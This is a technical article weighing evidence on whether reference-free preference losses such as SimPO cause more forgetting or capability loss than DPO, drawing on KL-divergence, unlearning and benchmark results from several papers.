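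They searched for the best SFT model and used it as the starting point for every method. Then they trained with DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO over a grid of settings, including the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The table shows the results at each method's best setting. The paper gives most of these results as percentage changes from DPO, which are converted here to absolute values. The third row divides the divergence by the mean length.

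| | DPO | Length-normalized DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the SFT model, per response | 55.0 | 40.7 | 43.6 |
| Mean response length, in tokens | 119.8 | 100.8 | 92.4 |
| KL divergence per token | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Win rate against the SFT model | 60.7% | 62.0% | 63.7% |

SimPO's divergence from the SFT model was 20.7% lower than DPO's, but its answers were also 22.9% shorter, so the divergence per token was about the same. Compared with length-normalized DPO, SimPO's divergence was 7% higher per response and 17% higher per token. Length could also explain part of that per-token difference, if training changes the opening words of an answer more than the rest.

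Each result comes from a method's single best run. The search covered 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO, but only six values of β for length-normalized DPO and five for DPO. Choosing from more runs tends to raise the best score, and it makes the chosen run's divergence partly a matter of luck.

The order changes when worse settings are included. Among the top 10% of each method's runs, DPO had the lowest average divergence. Ahrabian and colleagues explain that many DPO runs failed to learn anything beyond the SFT model, so they stayed close to it. The anchor to the reference model may have held those runs back. At β = 0.5, DPO's weight on a pair falls to 0.1 once the gap has widened by about 4 nats, and Ahrabian and colleagues found that lower values of β gave better but less predictable results.

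They still warn that SimPO could diverge drastically from its starting point and lose performance on other benchmarks, and they say their experiments show such divergence. But the figures at the best settings don't support calling the divergence drastic. They left tests on other benchmarks to later work. They recommend SimPO as the first method to try for general use, with β at 1.0 or 1.5 and γ near 1.2, because its results depended less on the settings.

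### The same choice in machine unlearning

Machine unlearning offers another pair of losses, one with a reference model and one without. Developers use unlearning to try to remove particular content, such as private data, from a model that has already learned it. They train on a forget set of that content and usually add an imitation loss on a retain set of other material.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each response in the forget set as a rejected response with no chosen partner. SimNPO, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, derived from SimPO, drops the reference and divides by length:

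$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)]\big)\Big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\bar\ell_\theta(y)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

NPO multiplies each response's gradient by $2\sigma(\beta[\ell_\theta(y)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y)])$, which is 1 for every response at the start. With β = 0.1, it falls to 0.2 once the response's log-probability has fallen by 22 nats. SimNPO normally sets γ to zero, which makes its multiplier $2\sigma(\beta\bar\ell_\theta(y))/|y|$, so it depends on how probable the response is now. With β = 2, and ignoring the division by length, a response that the model has memorized with a probability of 0.99 per token starts with a multiplier of 0.99, while a response with a probability of 0.33 per token starts at 0.2.

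Fan and colleagues describe a "reference model bias" in NPO. The method applies as much unlearning pressure to text the model has barely memorized as to text it has memorized well, and in the early steps it behaves like plain gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the forget set without limit. They also note that deleting only the reference from NPO's gradient would produce gradient ascent. On TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, gradient ascent reduced the model's utility score from 0.62 to zero. SimNPO avoids this because its multiplier shrinks as the response becomes improbable in absolute terms.

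With Llama-2-7B-chat on TOFU, SimNPO kept slightly more utility than NPO (0.58 against 0.57), and its answers were harder to distinguish from those of a model retrained without the forget set (a p-value of 0.99 against 0.79). On MUSE, a benchmark of news and books, SimNPO scored 39.7 for knowledge of the retained news and NPO scored 37.6. For the retained books, SimNPO scored 48.3 and NPO 23.7. The original models scored 54.3 on news and 67.0 on books.

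They also measured distance directly in a small experiment, where they trained GPT-2 on sequences from several random processes and then had it unlearn some of them. When one of the processes to be forgotten produced shorter sequences than the others, NPO had to move further in KL divergence from the correct probabilities on the retained process to forget the shorter one equally well. Here the anchored method did more damage to what the model was meant to retain, though the setting was built to expose this weakness.

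In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) got a different result on one of two datasets. They built the first, LPF, from 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain about little-known historical facts, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model failed on every paraphrase of its question. The second, RWKU, concerns famous people, and the accuracies shown are for its question-and-answer format. They also compared the unlearned model's replies to ordinary instructions with the original model's, where a win rate of 0.50 means equal quality. The repetition score measures the variety of word sequences in those replies, so a low score means repetitive text. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

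| | Forget accuracy (lower is better) | Retain accuracy | MMLU | Repetition score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPF, original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 76.0 | 60.1 | 59.6 | 637 | 0.50 |
| LPF, NPO | 6.0 | 44.8 | 57.6 | 447 | 0.27 |
| LPF, SimNPO | 32.0 | 50.4 | 57.7 | 101 | 0.10 |
| RWKU, original Phi-3-mini | 78.6 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 708 | 0.50 |
| RWKU, NPO | 50.4 | 38.0 | 62.8 | 738 | 0.48 |
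| RWKU, SimNPO | 42.7 | 45.6 | 62.6 | 717 | 0.47 |

On LPF, SimNPO left the model barely able to hold a conversation, while on RWKU, SimNPO and NPO preserved general ability about equally. Both methods used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ on RWKU, but on LPF, SimNPO used 2 × 10⁻⁵ and NPO used 9 × 10⁻⁶. The preliminary search didn't test the two methods at a shared rate either, since it tried only 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SimNPO and nothing above 1 × 10⁻⁵ for NPO. Adjusting the weight of the retain loss on LPF left SimNPO's win rate between 0.06 and 0.12. In a longer LPF run without paraphrases in the training data, both methods had a win rate of 0.12, although SimNPO's text was still much more repetitive.

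The two papers also measure utility differently. TOFU's score comes from questions with known answers, and by that kind of test SimNPO looks fine on LPF too, with higher retain accuracy than NPO and the same MMLU score. The damage appeared only when the model wrote freely. However, Fan and colleagues saw repeated text in some samples from NPO but not from SimNPO, so repetition isn't limited to the loss without a reference.

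Unlearning is an imperfect guide to preference training because it has no chosen response and the retain loss gives both methods a kind of anchor. But as in the grid search, removing the reference had no consistent effect, and the settings could matter more than whether there was a reference.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a model usually can't move far without losing some of its old skills. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding. They trained some models with SFT and others with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty. At the same level of skill on the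 new task, the SFT models had forgotten far more than the GRPO models.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on the KL divergence of the starting model from the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. In a toy problem, they pretrained a three-layer network on 500 images of digits and 500 of clothing, then trained it to classify digits as odd or even and measured how much it forgot about clothing. They report that a quadratic curve through these results has an R² of 0.96, meaning it accounts for 96% of the variation in forgetting. For language models, R² was lower, at 0.71, which they attribute partly to noisy estimates.

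The toy problem allowed a stronger test than a correlation. Any even digit counts as a correct answer for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of labels give perfect accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set closest in KL divergence to the pretrained network and used it to train a network with SFT. This network forgot less than the one trained by reinforcement learning, which suggests that distance matters more than the algorithm. Other measures predicted forgetting less well. The KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the trained model's own outputs, had an R² of 0.93, and no measure of weight change exceeded 0.58.

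They also explain why reinforcement learning stays close to the starting model without a penalty. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and both B and C are correct. Training on the model's own correct answers raises B and C in proportion, toward 0.75 and 0.25. The divergence from the starting model is then ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. If the training data come from another model and contain only C, SFT leads to a model that always answers C, which is equally accurate but has a divergence of 2.30 nats.

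One of their experiments bears directly on reference-free preference training. On the science questions, they added a loss that they call SimPO, with correct responses as chosen and another model's wrong answers as rejected:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)-1\big)$$

The model trained with a reference-free loss moved about as far as the SFT model and forgot about as much, while two forms of reinforcement learning on the model's own answers reached the same accuracy with much less divergence. The reference-free loss uses total log-probabilities instead of averages, so it lacks half of SimPO's design and is closer to CPO without the SFT term. The learning rates ranged from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, whereas Ahrabian and colleagues tried none above 2 × 10⁻⁵. The experiment also had no DPO run, so we can't tell from it whether a reference model would have kept the trained model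 closer to its starting point.

### Distance or data?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting on other tasks. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or arithmetic puzzles (Countdown), and measured the average drop in accuracy on the tasks they had not trained for. They compared GRPO with ordinary SFT, which imitated correct answers from a larger model, and with "Self-SFT", which imitated correct answers from the starting model itself. The table gives the KL divergence, estimated on 100 examples, followed by the drop in percentage points.

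| | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

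Across all the results, the correlation between divergence and drop is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for 27% of the variation, compared with the 71% that Shenfeld and colleagues obtained with a curve. The correlation is weak partly because it pools tasks with very different scales. A divergence of 70.6 went with no forgetting on Countdown, while one of 3.0 went with a drop of 14 points on MMLU. Within each row, GRPO always has the smallest divergence and the smallest drop. But between the two kinds of SFT, the one with the larger divergence forgot more in only two of the six rows. KL divergence therefore distinguishes reinforcement learning from imitation, but it is a poor guide to which of two imitation runs forgot more.

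Chen and colleagues attribute reduced forgetting to on-policy data, meaning responses the current model writes during training. To test whether the anchor to the reference model was the cause instead, they ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was about the same, except when they trained Llama models on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older and simpler on-policy algorithm, learned less than GRPO but caused similarly little forgetting in most cases. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MMLU, SFT gained 11.1 points on that task and lost 38.5 on other tasks, while REINFORCE gained 8.6 and lost nothing.

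Their explanation comes from a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, in which one peak represents old knowledge and another the new task. If the model has only a single peak, training on its own samples loses slightly more of the old peak than imitation does (0.70 against 0.64 of the overlap). If the model already has two peaks, training on its own samples can move the second toward the new task and leave the first almost unchanged, whereas imitation moves probability away from the old peak to cover the new one. But training on the model's own samples also causes forgetting when the new task is far from anything the model already does.

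Chen and colleagues had the model write new responses at the start of each pass through the data, rather than at every step, and trained it to imitate the correct ones. It matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting. Writing all the responses once, before training, was not enough, as the Self-SFT column shows.

Most preference training uses responses of that last kind, or responses from other models. In the SimPO paper, Meng and colleagues sampled the pairs once from the starting model for the instruction-tuned models and used public pairs for the others. They trained DPO and SimPO on the same fixed data, so neither had whatever protection on-policy responses give. Chen and colleagues tested imitation and reinforcement learning, not losses on preference pairs. The small models in the table were also trained at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴, five times the highest in the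 grid search of Ahrabian and colleagues. A preference run with gentler settings may forget much less.

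## Which reasoning and knowledge scores fall, and by how much?

The forgetting experiments above used imitation and reinforcement learning. For losses on preference pairs, the broadest evidence is an appendix to the SimPO paper from 2024, in which Meng and colleagues ran their trained models through six standard tests:

- GSM8K has about 1,300 math word problems at primary-school level.
- MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.
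- ARC has multiple-choice science questions from school exams.
- HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.
- TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to popular misconceptions.
- Winograd tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

In five of these tests, the model only has to choose among given answers. GSM8K requires it to write out a solution, so it loses the point if it makes one arithmetic mistake or gives the final answer in an unexpected format.

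### Math falls while most other scores hold or rise

Meng and colleagues started from two versions each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, a "Base" version with a simple SFT stage and an off-the-shelf "Instruct" version. The table gives the average change from the starting model across all four, in percentage points.

| | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| ARC | +3.0 | +3.6 |
| HellaSwag | +2.2 | +1.4 |
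| TruthfulQA | +7.0 | +8.8 |
| Winograd | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K | −8.3 | −11.0 |
| Average of the six | +0.6 | +0.4 |

The average in the last row hides a large loss in math. SimPO raised Llama-3-Base's average across the six tests by 1.1 points, but only because the model gained 14.1 points on TruthfulQA. Its score on GSM8K, a math test, fell by 14.8 points, or about a third.

Knowledge, as far as MMLU measures it, barely changed. Across the nine preference methods in the appendix, the change was between −1.4 and +0.3 points on three of the starting models. Mistral-Base varied more, from −2.7 to +3.1. SimPO had the lowest score of the nine on both Llama models, though its largest loss was 1.4 points.

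TruthfulQA scores rose in 33 of the 36 combinations of method and starting model and fell slightly in the other three, all on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues suspect that the preference data contain examples that reward truthfulness, and that prompts resembling ARC and HellaSwag explain the gains on those two benchmarks. They did not test either idea.

### GSM8K, method by method

R-DPO keeps DPO's reference model and adds a term for the difference in length between the two responses, which discourages the model from learning to write longer answers. The last column shows the average change from the starting model.

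| Method | Reference model | SFT term | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | | 28.13 | 40.49 | 46.32 | 68.69 | |
| DPO | yes | no | 21.76 | 40.33 | 38.67 | 49.81 | −8.3 |
| R-DPO | yes | no | 18.12 | 37.00 | 39.27 | 43.90 | −11.3 |
| IPO | yes | no | 27.14 | 39.42 | 22.67 | 58.23 | −9.0 |
| KTO | yes | no | 38.51 | 38.82 | 38.97 | 57.01 | −2.6 |
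| SimPO | no | no | 22.21 | 35.25 | 31.54 | 50.72 | −11.0 |
| CPO | no | yes | 33.06 | 38.74 | 46.93 | 67.40 | +0.6 |
| ORPO | no | yes | 42.15 | 36.85 | 50.04 | 64.59 | +2.5 |
| SLiC-HF | no | yes | 33.74 | 39.65 | 48.82 | 66.57 | +1.3 |
| RRHF | no | yes | 4.78 | 37.76 | 44.28 | 66.11 | −7.7 |

With about 1,300 questions, two equally good models can score three or four points apart by chance. DPO and SimPO are therefore indistinguishable on Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Instruct, while SimPO scores 5.1 and 7.1 points lower on the other two. Each score comes from one training run, and nobody reported how much scores vary between runs.

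Keeping the reference model did not seem to protect math skills. The four methods that keep it lowered math scores by an average of 7.8 points, against 2.8 for the five without it. IPO more than halved Llama-3-Base's score, and R-DPO lowered Llama-3-Instruct's by nearly 25 points, more than SimPO did. CPO and SLiC-HF, which have no reference model, never lowered a score by more than about two points.

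Whether a method has an SFT term separates the methods better. Those with one lost 0.8 points on average, compared with 8.4 for those without. Meng and colleagues treat ORPO as an exception to the general pattern of drops and think its SFT term is the reason, but their own figures show it losing 3.6 points on Mistral-Instruct and 4.1 on Llama-3-Instruct.

RRHF is the obvious exception, despite its SFT term. After RRHF training, Mistral-Base's math score fell from 28.13 to 4.78, the worst result in the table, and its ARC score fell by 6.2 points. Meng and colleagues don't explain either drop.

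A repeat of the Llama-3-Instruct experiment used pairs labeled by a stronger reward model. DPO (54.5), R-DPO (53.0), IPO (56.3) and SimPO (55.7) again fell far below the starting score of 68.7, while CPO, SLiC-HF and ORPO stayed within two points of it. KTO recovered to 66.4 and RRHF slipped to 58.7, so neither fits the rule about SFT terms this time.

### Why an SFT term might protect math

A decomposition by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, suggests a mechanism. They write the update from any loss on a preference pair as two pushes, one that raises the chosen response and one that lowers the rejected response. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights, and let $d_w$ and $d_l$ be the strengths of the pushes. If the steps are very small, the log-probability of the chosen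 response changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\ell_\theta(y_w)}{dt}=d_w\,\lVert s_w\rVert^2-d_l\,\langle s_w,s_l\rangle$$

The second term is a side effect of lowering the probability of the rejected response. When the two gradients point in similar directions, which Chen, Wu and colleagues find is typical, this also lowers the probability of the preferred response.

In DPO the two strengths are always equal, and both are 0.05 at the start of training with β = 0.1. If $\lVert s_w\rVert^2$ is 1 and the inner product is 1.2, the chosen response changes at a rate of 0.05 − 0.06 = −0.01, so it becomes less likely. SimPO's strengths are also equal when the two responses have the same length, so the chosen response again becomes less likely. CPO adds the weight of its SFT term to $d_w$ alone. With a weight of 1, as in the experiments of Meng and colleagues, the rate becomes 1.05 − 0.06 = 0.99, and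 the chosen response becomes more likely.

The reference model affects how strongly training raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, but not the balance between the two. This fits the GSM8K results, where scores fall under both DPO and SimPO. Meng and colleagues also suspect that the loss may not make the chosen responses more likely, as in their "2 + 2" example.

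RRHF is again an exception to this pattern, because its SFT term also raises $d_w$ alone. Making the chosen answers more likely is evidently not enough to preserve a model's arithmetic ability.

The methods with an SFT term may also have lost less math ability simply because they changed the models less. On Llama-3-Instruct, CPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 2.9 points and lowered the GSM8K score by 1.3, while SimPO raised the win rate by 18.7 points and lowered GSM8K by 18.0. Across all nine methods on that model, the correlation between the gain in chat and the loss in math is about 0.9. The correlation is weaker on Mistral-Instruct (0.7) and Llama-3-Base (0.6), and slight on Mistral-Base (0.2), where ORPO improved chat by 6.3 points and math by 14.0. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO, most of the lost math performance returned, but much of the chat gain disappeared.

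### How much of the drop comes from the test?

Meng and colleagues suggest that the drop could also come from the choice of training data, the training settings, or a mismatch of chat templates, which are the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. A model trained with one template can score badly when tested with another, even if it hasn't lost any skill.

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that Meng and colleagues had released. They gave it eight worked examples before each GSM8K question, where Meng and colleagues gave five. The model scored 72.93, against 75.06 for the starting model, a loss of about 2 points. The SimPO paper reports a loss of 18 points.

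The two groups very probably tested the same model, since they also measured almost the same win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (43.4% and 44.7%). If so, most of the reported drop for that model depends on the test setup. Some of the effect may still be real, because a later SimPO model from the same starting point lost 21 points on a third version of GSM8K, with no worked examples, when Meng and colleagues trained it at their highest learning rate.

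A score that changes by 16 points with the test format is a poor measure of lost reasoning. The figures in the GSM8K table are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how much mathematical ability any one model lost.

### Independent comparisons on the same data

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO, so comparisons by other groups are stronger evidence. Two of these groups trained the same starting models on the same preference pairs, once with DPO and once with SimPO.

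In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) set out to show that a model can improve by learning from pairs of mediocre responses. They took the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and trained it to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Their main experiments used DPO. They also ran SimPO to check that the result didn't depend on the algorithm, searching over two dataset sizes, four learning rates and four settings of β and γ.

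Lu and colleagues tested SamPO, a variant of DPO that keeps the reference model and compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses. They compared it with other methods on UltraFeedback, starting from the SFT version of Tülu 2 (13 billion parameters) and from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

In the next table, IFEval measures whether an answer obeys checkable instructions, such as a minimum word count.

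| Starting model | Training | GSM8K | MMLU | TruthfulQA | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B (Geng and colleagues) | none | 76.0 | 66.1 | 46.8 | 71.3 | 12.2 |
| | DPO | 83.4 | 69.4 | 57.7 | 78.6 | 36.1 |
| | SimPO | 81.8 | 67.8 | 57.9 | 77.8 | 28.4 |
| Tülu 2, 13B (Lu and colleagues) | none | 40.6 | 55.5 | 33.8 | 37.2 | 10.0 |
| | DPO | 43.4 | 56.1 | 39.7 | 43.2 | 15.0 |
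| | SimPO | 29.6 | 56.1 | 38.3 | 47.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Lu and colleagues) | none | 75.1 | 63.9 | 36.5 | 49.4 | 22.9 |
| | DPO | 75.6 | 64.1 | 40.4 | 51.8 | 23.2 |
| | SimPO | 75.1 | 63.4 | 39.5 | 60.4 | 31.3 |

On Tülu 3, DPO and SimPO both improved math and knowledge scores, though SimPO improved them slightly less. The average across Geng and colleagues' eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4 with DPO and to 62.4 with SimPO. Most of that one-point difference comes from the chat test, AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the averages are 66.1 for DPO and 65.8 for SimPO.

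SimPO scored below the starting model only on HumanEval, a test of 164 short programming problems, where it lost 0.2 points. DPO lost 1.8 points there, so SimPO, which uses no reference model, led 86.0 to 84.4, a difference of two or three problems. SimPO also beat DPO on the hard reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (70.6 to 69.4) but trailed it on the competition problems in MATH (40.6 to 42.6).

The Tülu 2 result looks much worse for SimPO. SimPO scored 29.57 on GSM8K, 11 points below the starting model, while DPO scored 43.44. But SimPO averaged slightly higher than DPO (55.8 to 55.1) on the other four accuracy tests Lu and colleagues ran, which include PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

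Their experiment also has a control that the SimPO paper's benchmark appendix lacks, a DPO variant that keeps the reference model, averages the log-ratios over each response, and then multiplies the averages by the mean length of the two responses. This variant is close to length-normalized DPO and scored 42.15 on GSM8K, so averaging over tokens alone doesn't explain SimPO's fall.

Several things besides the missing reference could still explain the result. SimPO has a constant margin, ran for one pass through the data instead of three, and used the highest learning rate in the range that Meng and colleagues had searched. SimPO normally improves chat, but in this run its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell below the starting model's. A run that makes both chat and math worse looks badly tuned, so it is weak evidence of what a well-tuned one would lose.

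On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the math gap nearly disappeared. SimPO scored the same as the starting model, and DPO scored half a point higher. SimPO was well ahead on IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. The learning rate here was 4 × 10⁻⁷, less than half of what Lu and colleagues used for Tülu 2.

They also trained a hybrid that adds an SFT term to DPO, because no method in the SimPO paper's GSM8K comparison has both a reference model and an SFT term. The hybrid scored 41.85 with Tülu 2 and 75.59 with Llama-3, about the same as DPO. DPO alone had not lowered either model's score, so the SFT term had no loss to reverse.

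The four starting models in the SimPO paper and these three give seven comparisons of DPO and SimPO. On GSM8K, SimPO's scores range from 13.9 points below DPO's to 0.9 above, with a median of 1.6 below. On MMLU, the median is 0.3 points below, and the largest deficit is 1.6.

### A collapse at β = 0.1

Lu and colleagues first wanted to run every method with their DPO settings, a β of 0.1 and three passes through the data. They report that SimPO's performance collapsed under those settings, so they went back to a β of 2.5 and a single pass. They give no scores for the collapsed runs.

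The loss explains this outcome. DPO multiplies β by a total over the whole response, while SimPO multiplies it by an average per token. For a 300-token response, a β of 0.1 in DPO corresponds to a β of 30 in SimPO, so using 0.1 in SimPO makes the restraint on drift 300 times weaker.

With β = 2.5 and γ = 0.3, the values in the Tülu 2 run, SimPO's weight on a pair drops to 0.1 once the chosen response leads the rejected one by 1.0 nat per token. With β = 0.1 and the same γ, the lead has to reach 25 nats per token. Even if the model were certain of every token in the chosen response, it would have to give the rejected one a typical per-token probability of about one in 70 billion. In practice the weight never falls that far, so training keeps pushing the two responses apart through all three passes over the data, which is long enough to harm the model.

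A small β also shrinks the gradient, but this offers little protection because Lu and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients.

A reference model would not have ruled out this kind of failure, since DPO also collapsed at a very small β in Huang and colleagues' summarization experiment. But the SimPO collapse does show that a developer can ruin a model by switching from one loss to the other without adjusting β.

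### Newer models, code and safety

Preference training may not have to hurt math. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on five public datasets with two newer starting models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, after SFT on the Tülu data. GSM8K scores rose in all ten runs, by 0.2 to 6.1 points.

One of the five datasets was UltraFeedback, which Meng and colleagues had used for their Base models. The GSM8K scores of those Base models fell by 6.4 and 7.7 points after DPO, while those of the newer models rose by 2.3 and 3.7. The newer models started with scores above 70, compared with 28 and 46 for the Base models, though the training and test set-ups also differed. Math scores did not fall under either DPO or SimPO for Gemma 2, a newer model that Meng and colleagues added later.

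Keeping the reference model did not always prevent capability loss in these runs. When Djuhera and colleagues trained the Llama model on a dataset of only programming tasks, its HumanEval score rose from 57.9 to 70.7, but ARC fell by 9.9 points and HellaSwag by 7.0. Qwen, trained on the same pairs, gained slightly on ARC and HellaSwag. All ten runs used DPO, so they don't show whether a reference-free loss would have done better or worse.

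Geng and colleagues tested the safety of their DPO models but not of their SimPO model. The DPO model in the table above refused openly unsafe requests about as often as before (96.3% against 96.2%), but its resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal, fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. DPO training on the original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it less, to 79.1%. They blame the prompts in the data, and suggest that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model passed on its own weakness, since it is easier to jailbreak than the smaller Qwen model. The reference model did not prevent this loss, whatever its cause.

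The gains that accompanied these losses on Arena-Hard disappeared when a newer AI model judged the answers. Arena-Hard consists of 500 technical questions, and an AI judge compares each answer to one from GPT-4. In the SimPO paper, Llama-3-Base rose from 3.3% to 15.9% with DPO and to 23.4% with SimPO. OpenAI has since retired that judge, and *LSC-DPO* (2026) re-evaluated the released models with GPT-4.1. The starting model now came first with 26.4%, followed by CPO (22.4%), SimPO (20.1%) and DPO (16.3%), and SLiC-HF came last with 7.7%. On a newer and harder set of questions, the starting model scored 9.2%, CPO 7.4%, DPO 2.3% and SimPO 1.8%.

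Taken at face value, the scores show that every method made the model worse at technical problems, whether or not it used a reference model. But the starting model scored eight times as high as it did under the old judge on the same questions, while SimPO's score hardly changed. The difference could come from how the new judge scores answers or from a change in how the models produced them. *LSC-DPO* treats the old and new scores as possibly not comparable and leaves Arena-Hard out of its main evaluation.

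## Is the missing reference the cause, or the learning rate, the data and the starting model?

After Meng and colleagues released their SimPO versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, many users complained that the models did worse than the original on tests such as GSM8K and MMLU. In September 2024, the researchers added an appendix to their paper in which they repeated the training at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the model's weights. They also applied SimPO to Gemma-2-9B-it, a newer model from Google. The prompts for the GSM8K and MMLU tests in this table included no worked examples.

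| Starting model | Training and learning rate | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| | SimPO, 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| | SimPO, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| | SimPO, 1 × 10⁻⁶ (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | none | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| | DPO | 67.8 | 88.5 | 72.2 |
| | SimPO, 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
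| | SimPO, 8 × 10⁻⁷ (released) | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| | SimPO, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, Llama 3 achieved two-thirds of the released model's gain in chat and lost only 1.5 points in math. Doubling the rate added 9.1 points in chat but lowered math by another 19.6 points and MMLU by 7.4. None of these runs used a reference model, so its absence alone can't explain the damage.

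Some of the MMLU loss depends on how the test is prompted. A model with the same chat score and learning rate, almost certainly the released one, lost only 0.6 points on MMLU when the prompt included five worked examples.

### Why did Gemma 2 keep its scores?

At a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, which damaged Llama 3, Gemma 2 kept its math score and lost 1.2 points on MMLU. DPO did slightly better on math than any SimPO run, but the largest gap was 1.1 points, which could easily be chance on a test of about 1,300 questions.

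Meng and colleagues built the preference data the same way for both models, so the data are not an obvious explanation. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, had each starting model write several answers per prompt, and labelled the answers with the same reward model. The preference pairs still differ, because each model wrote its own answers.

Llama 3's math score was nearly flat up to a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and then fell sharply. Gemma 2's score might also fall at a higher rate, but nobody trained it above 1 × 10⁻⁶. The same learning rate can also change some models more than others. The optimizer, Adam, moves each weight by an amount roughly proportional to the learning rate, which is a larger relative change in a model with smaller weights.

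Llama 3 may have changed more than Gemma 2 during training. Its chat score rose by 27.7 points in the run that damaged its math, compared with at most 21.3 for Gemma 2. When Llama 3 gained only 18.6 points, it kept its math ability, as Gemma 2 did. Win rates aren't strictly comparable between models, but measuring each model's KL divergence from its starting point would test this explanation. Meng and colleagues suspect an underlying difference between the two models and leave it for others to investigate.

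### What would a clean test hold fixed?

DPO and SimPO differ in length normalization and the margin as well as in the reference model. A single loss can cover both SimPO and length-normalized DPO:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\bar\ell_\theta(y_w)-\bar\ell_\theta(y_l)\big]-\alpha\beta\big[\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)-\bar\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big)$$

The objective is SimPO when α = 0 and length-normalized DPO when α = 1 and γ = 0. Changing α alone would also change the average margin, so isolating the effect of α requires adjusting γ to compensate.

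Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response an average log-probability 0.3 nats higher than the rejected one in pair A, and 0.1 nats lower in pair B. With β = 2, length-normalized DPO gives the pairs margins of 0.6 and −0.2, which average 0.2. SimPO with γ = 0.2 has the same average margin. At the start of training, length-normalized DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.5, while SimPO gives A 0.40 and B 0.60. The weights sum to 1 under both methods, so the reference model affects only how that total is divided between the pairs.

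The two runs would also need the same starting model, preference pairs, number of training passes and test prompts. Researchers should compare the runs at several learning rates, since any single rate might suit one loss better. They should also compare runs with similar gains in chat, because a method can preserve old skills just by changing the model less.

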